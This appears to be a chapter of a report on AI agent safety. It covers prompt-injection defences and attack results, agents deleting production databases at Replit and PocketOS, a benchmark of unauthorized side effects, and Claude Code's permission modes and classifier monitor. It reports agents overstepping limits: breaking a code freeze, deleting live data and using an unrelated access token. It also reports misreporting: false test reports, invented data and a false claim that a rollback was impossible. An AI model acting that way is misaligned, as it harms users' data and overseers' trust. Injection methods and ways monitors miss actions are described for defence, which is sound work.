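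OpenAI has used this method, or earlier versions of it, on every model since GPT-5.3, and attack success rates have fallen quickly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%, an eighteenfold reduction.

The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was smaller, about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Spread evenly over the 15 attempts, those rates are roughly 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still less than a fourfold improvement. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, because the internal tests use GPT-Red's attacks, which resemble those in training.

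The gain also does not carry over to every model in a family. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. Sol therefore failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra, and a user may not know which of the two is reading a page.

The main drawback is the computing power required. OpenAI compares the training of GPT-Red to some of its largest training runs of that type. In evaluations of their own models, OpenAI found no loss in GPT-5.6's ability to do ordinary work, and Google DeepMind (2025) found no significant effect on Gemini.

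**Automated attack search** finds weaknesses that developers then try to remove through training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its use on the Atlas browser. An attacking model generated an injection, and a simulator showed how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacking model used this record to revise the injection, repeating the process several times before producing a final version.

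One attack found this way used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this type, adjusted the safeguards around it, and sent the update to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's search has an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning. But the search cannot prove that the agent is safe, because finding nothing may only mean that the attacking model was not good enough. OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before and after the Atlas update, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

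### Defences around the model

Classifiers are separate models that look for hidden instructions in incoming content before the assistant acts on it. Google uses them in Gemini alongside other measures, such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm certain actions. Anthropic's result for Opus 4.6 is the best public measure of how much such additions help. Safeguards cut attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a useful reduction that still left attackers succeeding more often than not.

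Every classifier also lets some attacks through and blocks some harmless pages, including articles about prompt injection. Making it stricter stops more attacks but blocks more harmless pages. Checking also takes computing power. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use takes significant computing power, although that monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model as well as injections.

Other designs **keep untrusted text from choosing actions**. In the phone comparison, the assistant could write its plan from the user's request alone: fetch five pages, take the price and conditions from each, and add up the costs. A second model with no tools would read the pages and return only numbers and a few fixed labels. Ordinary software would then carry out the plan. A hidden instruction could still make the second model report a false price, but it couldn't make the assistant send an email,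 because the plan has no step that sends one.

This protection does not depend on how persuasive the text is, so repeated attempts do not make the blocked actions more likely to succeed. It also makes the assistant less flexible, because an assistant with a fixed plan can't follow a seller's link to another document or change what it does in response to an incoming email.

Removing tools would not have stopped many of the contest's attacks, because Gray Swan chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking the wrong email as read. An assistant that manages an inbox needs permission to mark emails as read, so the design also has to control which text the assistant treats as instructions when it uses that permission.

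### Falling rates or fixed limits

OpenAI wrote in the Atlas post that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Gavish (2026) takes the same view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Both argue that combining a more robust model with classifiers, monitoring and confirmations makes attacks so difficult that few attackers will succeed. An attacker who gets past the model would still have to get past the other layers.

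The layers add more protection when they fail on different attacks. If a model resists 99% of attacks and a classifier independently catches 90% of the rest, one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if the wording that misleads the model also misleads the classifier, the classifier adds much less. Gray Swan's template, which worked on nine models, suggests that language models share some weaknesses.

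Confirmations can reduce unauthorized transactions without reducing data leaks. In workplace tests with unclear instructions and confusing permissions, which were not specifically about prompt injection, a policy specifying when to request approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The same policy cut Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. A model requests approval when it detects a purchase, but it may not detect that a message reveals private data.

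Dziemian and colleagues argue that training alone is not enough, and call for designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from their decisions. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder. In June, after 6,000 attempts to break one system had failed, he still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

The arithmetic supports his caution. If the 6,000 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.05%, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts also don't measure how often someone more skilled than the people who made them would succeed.

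Fixed limits can also fail. Paul and Rehberger both got data out without breaking the rules meant to stop them. A limit therefore gives a guarantee only for the actions it actually blocks, and finding the gaps takes the same kind of attack search that developers use on their models. But once someone finds a gap, engineers can close it completely, whereas training only makes the next attack less likely to work. OpenAI's check for public addresses, for example, would have closed the gap Paul used.

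Attack success rates have probably fallen far enough for an assistant to compare phone prices, provided it has no access to the user's mail, memory or money. An assistant that can transfer savings or send confidential files needs limits outside the model, because an attacker can keep trying and has to succeed only once.

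## A coding agent deletes a production database: Replit in July 2025

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies. Replit's browser-based service builds software from plain-language requests. Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

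### Nine days in July

Lemkin was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app and leaves the programming to an AI. He spent more than 100 hours on it in nine days and posted about it as he went. At first he was delighted. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent used invented data and false test reports to hide bugs, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

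Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the software or its data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent's instructions ruled out further changes "without explicit permission". On July 18 Lemkin announced that the agent had still deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

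When Lemkin asked the agent about the deletion, it confirmed it, called it a "catastrophic failure" and rated its severity at 95 out of 100. It also told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. The next day Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

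### What the agent's explanation is worth

Two central facts come from Replit rather than the agent. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database while working in development. In an announcement listed by PulseAugur, Replit also acknowledged that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data.

The agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty, and many reports repeated this as the cause. This is weak evidence, because a model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text. It can accurately describe earlier commands that are still in its context window, but there is no comparable record of a motive. Lemkin also supplied much of the answer by asking whether the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. The full log of commands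 would be better evidence, but the public accounts rely mainly on Lemkin's screenshots.

The agent's claim about the rollback was false. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which would explain why it didn't know the answer but not why it answered so confidently. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's account of the loss if he had known what he had since learned.

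Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters may have been about the freeze, other errors, or both. SaaStr's own account connects them to the freeze, while The Register quotes him mentioning them in a video about other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people.

### Which change would have saved the data

Four conditions made the deletion possible. The table considers what would have happened if Replit had changed only one of them.

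| Condition in July 2025 | Possible change | Enough to prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Development and live data in one database | A separate live database that the agent can't change | Yes; the agent would have deleted test data |
| Credentials with write access | Read-only access | Yes, but the agent couldn't have built the app's database |
| A freeze that existed only as text | Software that rejects changes during a freeze | Yes, while the freeze lasted |
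| No check before a destructive command | Approval by Lemkin | Probably, if he understood the command |

Separate databases for the preview and the live app would have been the best single change. The agent could have kept working, and Lemkin would not have had to declare a freeze in time or judge a command correctly. SaaStr also says that separation would have prevented the loss, and that Lemkin had never imagined the two shared a database.

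Repeating the instruction could not have given the same protection. The freeze was text in the model's context window, and the software that ran the agent's commands did not check for it. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such apps, and he said the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

### Replit's repairs

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said that over the weekend Replit had begun separating the databases automatically. He also promised to make restoring easier, add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without changing anything, and give the agent better access to documentation. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and said Replit would investigate what had happened.

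According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds live data. For most apps, it can read that data, but only through a read-only copy. This restriction would stop the deletion Lemkin described, even if the model badly misread its instructions.

The agent's changes can still affect live data when the user publishes a new version of the app, because Replit then copies structural changes, such as removed or renamed columns, from the development database to the live one. If the agent renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the new name, Replit deletes the data in that column. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval, but the user has to decide even if they can't understand the changes.

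The protection also covers only the live database that Replit manages. An app can instead use an outside database through a connection the user has added. If the agent can write to the database through that connection, it could delete live data, as happened in July 2025.

### PocketOS: separate environments, one powerful key

The best-documented case from 2026 involved a stronger model and a separate test environment. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On April 24, its founder, Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

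The agent tried to fix a problem with a login credential by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a delete request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API required no confirmation for the deletion, which also appeared to remove the backups. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

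Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate backups for disasters. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when he feared the loss was permanent. His customers still went through a weekend of disruption.

Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and environment, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Whoever is right, a token limited to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

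Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and listed the rules it had broken. The guess is plausible, but this explanation has the same weakness as the one Lemkin received. Crane's written rules are better evidence. They prohibited destructive commands, but as in Lemkin's case, this did not stop the agent.

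### A delay instead of a question

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions made by hand on its website for 48 hours but carried out deletions made through its API immediately. It had explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who lost a volume on April 13. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API.

Delaying a deletion suits automated work better than asking for confirmation. Many companies have scripts that delete old test systems at night, when nobody is there to confirm. With a delay, the script can finish and a person can still cancel the deletion. The delay also protects against mistakes that nobody recognized as dangerous at the time.

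A delay works only if someone notices the deletion before it becomes final. A deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. Railway emails a link for cancelling the deletion, which helps if someone reads the email. A delay can also confuse users. meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes a customer who kept repeating a deletion because the volume still appeared in the list. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

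Replit allows seven days to recover a removed production database. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to recover lost rows or tables in a database that still exists by returning the live data to an earlier point. The Core plan keeps seven days of history for this.

### When the command doesn't look destructive

Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a third case, from July 2026. According to this account, a developer connected Claude Opus 5, a still newer model, directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database without asking.

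The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma uses a temporary "shadow" database for this and empties it first, and the agent had named the live database as the shadow. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and two of the tables themselves disappeared. Backups and other sources restored only part of the data.

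A person asked to approve a comparison might well have said yes, and a filter that looks for words such as "delete" would probably have missed it. Prisma's makers have since changed the tool. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces a version with no shadow database and no reset command, because coding agents kept wiping live data. In that version, an agent can't delete data this way, whichever model is running the tool.

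The model behaved better after its mistake than the agent in the Replit case did. It stopped, checked the damage and told the developer without being asked. An early and accurate report gives the user more time to recover the data. Abdelwahab had written in April that agents tend to carry on after an error and sometimes make it worse. One case isn't enough to show that newer models have generally improved.

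In both 2026 cases, agents running on stronger models still made the basic mistake. They had powerful credentials that gave them access to live data, and they treated that data as disposable. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security products, and the count can't show how often agents fail without the number of successful runs.

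### Counting changes nobody asked for

Ordinary benchmarks would miss much of this damage. If the PocketOS agent had fixed the credential problem after deleting the database, a test that checked only the credential would have recorded a success.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the task and its side effects separately. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user's request authorized. The side effects, written W \ A, are the changes the agent made (W) that are not among those it was allowed to make (A). The only change allowed without a request is marking an email as read while dealing with it.

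A program replays the agent's changes and checks them against both the goal and the list, so no model has to judge the result. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint while a support ticket about the same problem is open. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and then added an unrequested comment to the ticket.

Each model attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total.

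| Model | Reached the goal | Made an unauthorized change | Change visible outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% | 8.5% |
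| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 14.4% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same success rate, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in three times as many runs. Across all models, 89.2% of runs reached the goal and 15.2% included an unauthorized change.

The paper's headline figure is that 12.8% of successful runs included such a change. About three quarters of the 252 successful runs with side effects came from 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. The agent was supposed to ask first, but these tasks had no goal to check, so every run counted as successful, even when the agent guessed. On the clear requests, the rate was 4.1%, with a margin of error from 2.2% to 6.4%.

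The lower figure is the better estimate of how often an agent carries out a clear request and then does something extra. Everyday rates may be lower still, because the researchers built a trap into every task. But guessing is also a failure, because the models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. They made a change first in 38.8% of those runs.

Side effects occurred in 22.1% of runs when the target belonged to a larger structure, such as a recurring meeting, and in 21.0% when related items were spread across several tools, compared with 9.4% when the target stood alone.

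The benchmark records whether a change was authorized, not how much harm it did, so an extra comment counts as much as a cancelled meeting. People can also disagree about what a request permits. Three volunteers reviewed 106 possible changes and reached a clear majority on 78, and that majority matched the benchmark on 72 of them. The tasks did not include coding, and developers have since released newer models.

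The researchers also tested a written rule telling the agent to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the rule cut GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorized changes from 18.3% to 5.2%. Such rules are therefore worth having, but 5.2% is still far too high for an agent that can delete a company's records. The rule also lowered the share of goals reached from 95.7% to 79.1%. Some of that loss would probably disappear in a real product, where the user could answer the agent's question and let it finish.

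### The same mistake in a chat assistant

The Replit agent's error would have had almost no consequences in a chat assistant's sandbox. If the assistant had deleted a spreadsheet of the same 1,206 executives there, Lemkin could have uploaded the file again from his own computer.

A connector with write access changes this, because its actions take effect outside the sandbox. If the assistant can edit the original customer database, recovery depends on whether the database service keeps deleted records, and for how long. The office benchmark is closer to this situation than the database cases are, because email and calendars are among the services people connect to chat assistants.

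Mistakes made through a connector are often smaller than a deleted database but harder to reverse. Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data because a copy existed, but a backup can't undo an email that an outsider has read. In the benchmark, 7.6% of runs included an unauthorized change that was visible outside the workspace. A user can reduce this risk for a mailbox by letting the assistant write drafts but not send them, since an unwanted draft takes a few seconds to delete.

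## Claude Code: from approving each step to supervising long runs

The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS could change live data with little to stop them. A developer who runs Claude Code on their own machine can create the same situation, because the agent can use any credentials it finds there. At first, developers controlled Claude Code mainly by approving its steps one at a time. Since August 2026, a second model has made most of those decisions by default.

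### One request on a developer's machine

Suppose a developer runs a website that compares phone contracts, and one of its automated tests starts failing. The test expects the 24-dollar contract from the earlier example to cost 736 dollars over two years, but the program returns 696. The developer types "fix the failing tests", a request that Anthropic also uses to explain how Claude Code works.

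1. Claude runs the tests to see which ones fail.
2. It reads the error message, which shows a difference of 40 dollars.
3. It searches the project for the code that adds up the cost.
4. It reads that code and finds that the 40-dollar set-up fee is missing.
5. It edits the file.
6. It runs the tests again.

The last step checks the work without relying on the model's own opinion of it, and chat assistants often lack such a check. But an agent could also make the test pass by changing the expected price to 696, so the developer should read the changed lines as well as the test result.

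For larger jobs, Claude can start subagents, each with its own context window. One might read the documentation for a software library while another searches the code. Only a summary of each subagent's work returns to the main conversation, so the main agent can't catch a mistake that the summary leaves out. A subagent also normally starts without the earlier conversation. If the developer said an hour ago not to touch the billing code, that instruction may not reach the subagent unless the main agent passes it on.

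### Fetching documentation

Claude Code can fetch web pages, for example to check how a library has changed since the model's training. The fetch tool in Claude chat refuses addresses that the model has composed, whereas approval in Claude Code depends mainly on the domain. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer before contacting a new site, unless the site is on a built-in list of trusted ones, such as Python's documentation. The developer can save the approval for that domain. Approving a domain allows any address on it, including one that carries private data to the site's owner.

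*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes how the tool handled an approved page request in October 2025. The tool converted the page to simply formatted text, cut it off at 100 KB and kept a copy for 15 minutes. If the site redirected the request to a different host, the tool reported the new address instead of following it, and Claude had to make another call. This kept an approved site from silently forwarding a request elsewhere. A small, fast model then read the page for Claude. As with the filtering programs described earlier, details dropped at this step might never reach the main model.

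A small programming error can defeat a domain check. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 tested only whether an address started with a trusted name such as modelcontextprotocol.io, when they should have compared the whole host name. The address modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com would have passed, even though it belongs to the owner of example.com, because the end of a web name determines who controls it. An attacker with such a name could have received requests that Claude Code sent without asking the user, possibly with private data in them. GitHub rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10, or high severity.

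The agent can also reach the internet without the fetch tool, because an ordinary shell command can download a page or upload a file. Limits on its internet access therefore have to cover shell commands too.

### Prompts, saved rules and sandboxes

In Manual mode, the developer sees three permission prompts while Claude Code repairs the phone website, one for each of the two test runs and one for the edit. According to Anthropic, reading and searching inside the project need no approval. If the developer saves a rule that always allows the test command, only the prompt for the edit remains. Developers can also save rules that forbid an action, and these apply in every mode.

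The modes differ in what Claude can do without asking and in who decides whether to allow other actions. The table simplifies Anthropic's current documentation.

| Mode | Runs without review | Who decides about other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading in the project, read-only commands | The user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the project | The user |
| Plan | Reading and research; edits wait for an approved plan | The user, or a classifier for commands |
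| Auto | Reading, plus edits in the project | A classifier |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus whatever the user has approved in advance | Nobody; Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody |

A saved rule can allow much more than the user intended. A rule for one test command allows little else, but a rule for all Python programs allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had saved a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent had allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions.

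Prompts and rules determine whether a command runs. A local sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a running command can reach. Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no network access by default. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the command and the list. If it approves, only that command can reach those hosts.

Such a sandbox could have blocked the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent's request had to reach the hosting company over the internet. It would not have helped if the developer had opened that connection to let the agent manage the hosting account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance. Each new ability needs its own configuration, and work that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

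### How carefully people read the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

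The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring both approvals would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone, and would still have missed 110.

Testers also became less attentive during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

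The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes can be harder to recognize. The study also came from the company that was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is so large that prompts at every step look like weak protection for most users.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading and covers only flagged sessions.

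### A classifier in place of the user

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's saved rules, except for very broad permissions such as permission to run any Python program. It generally lets Claude read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which can block them before they run.

Anthropic describes a two-stage design. A fast filter first answers yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. The default rules cover irreversible deletion, sending internal data to outsiders, changes to live systems and attempts to weaken security. In one example, which closely resembles the PocketOS case, an agent met a login error and began searching the machine for other access tokens. Auto mode should block that search because those tokens may belong to a different task.

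The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the calls. Neither Claude's argument that a deletion is safe nor the text of a malicious web page can therefore influence it directly. If a hidden instruction leads Claude to try to upload a file of passwords to an unknown site, the classifier doesn't receive the instruction, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the upload. However, it sometimes can't determine whether the name of a job or file came from a reliable source or from a guess.

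A separate check scans web pages, files and other tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads the results. Subagents need further checks because the main agent's assignment replaces the user's message and can make any task look authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment, each action and the finished work.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

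It also takes into account limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review". This is an improvement on the freeze at Replit, which no software outside the model enforced. But Claude Code can still lose a stated limit when it summarizes older messages, while a saved rule that forbids the action stays in force.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In tests reported by Anthropic, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of actions in which Claude went beyond the user's request, and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

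Miss rates vary widely with the test.

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach in Anthropic employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Computer-generated attempts to send out data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |
| Independent test with unclear permissions | 128 scenarios | 81% |

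The 17% figure is the best available estimate of how often the classifier misses ordinary mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It is also a share of dangerous actions, which are rare. If Claude overstepped in one of every 1,000 actions, it would do so ten times in 10,000 actions, and the classifier would miss one or two of those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) has not authorized a force-push, which can overwrite work that other people have already shared.

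The independent test focused on this kind of ambiguity. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version of auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in tasks about running computer systems. That figure depends partly on which actions the product sent to the classifier, not only on the classifier's judgement. The scenarios were also meant to be difficult, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The result is a poor estimate of everyday risk, but it is a good reason to state permissions precisely.

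Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, helped Anthropic improve the classifier by giving it a set of successful attacks. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

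When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, though Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that someone who reads every prompt carefully may lose some protection by switching to auto mode.

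### The same test on Codex

Codex has comparable settings. In Full Access mode it acts without approval, and in Auto-review mode a model examines its actions. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026, using 72 scenarios with hidden instructions and ten attempts at each. The results cover Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 for Claude, and GPT-5.6 Sol for Codex.

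| Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | 0.09% |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |

The table provides little evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. In Codex, far more attacks would have succeeded without auto-review, which stopped about 70% of them, so the choice of mode mattered a great deal for Codex users.

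One of the two companies paid for the comparison, which covers the products as they were in July. Both products used browser tools supplied by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since released stronger models.

### How long Claude runs and who interrupts it

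Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how developers supervised Claude Code before auto mode became the default. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length, which one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled, so the increase may partly reflect who was using the product and for what.

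People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of those sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% of turns for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more correction, and people who were comfortable with the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions users noticed in time.

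Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. Anthropic called these stops an important form of oversight. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, so the February figures may overstate how often it asks today.

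To estimate risk, the study used a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across calls, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The true chance is probably lower, because such actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

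Claude made these classifications from individual calls, without seeing the rest of the customer's system. It sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and it couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls concerned software engineering, so the averages may not apply to agents that handle money or medical records.

A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, up to April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At that level of use, reading every command would take up a substantial part of their working time.

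### Consumer browsing and Codex at work

There is no equally detailed public record of how people supervise consumer agents. The closest comparison is a December 2025 study by Yang and colleagues (separate from the Yang experiment on false tool results) of Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. It found that people used the agent for productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel, as summarized in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reports that productivity and learning were the largest categories, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that most use came from knowledge-intensive occupations.

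So Comet users delegated a wider range of tasks than Claude Code users, who mostly write software. But these findings describe early users of one company's product. Because they cover only what people delegated, they don't show whether someone booking a trip checks an agent's steps as closely as a programmer does.

Johnston and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, studied Codex in the first half of 2026. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these times from the requests of a small sample of users who had agreed to share data for training, and the estimates do not measure whether Codex completed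 the work.

About two thirds of individual and organizational users never had two agent turns running at once during the week studied, compared with only 10.7% of OpenAI staff. At some point, 28.6% of OpenAI staff ran five or more agents at once. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running day and night, which is too much work for anyone to approve step by step.

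OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product and know it unusually well, so their habits are a poor guide to the public's. Fewer than 1% of individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organizational users.

### Attackers with agents

Attackers also benefit from software that can work for hours without supervision. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining agents that defenders had designed to test their own systems with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned from failed attempts, but exploited no new kinds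 of weakness. For now, they are easy to detect because they generate so much activity. The agency believes ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, although attackers can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

### Coding controls move into chat

Coding agents and consumer assistants increasingly share software and controls. OpenAI built ChatGPT Work using Codex technology, and both products have an Auto-review feature. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew faster among non-developers than among developers.

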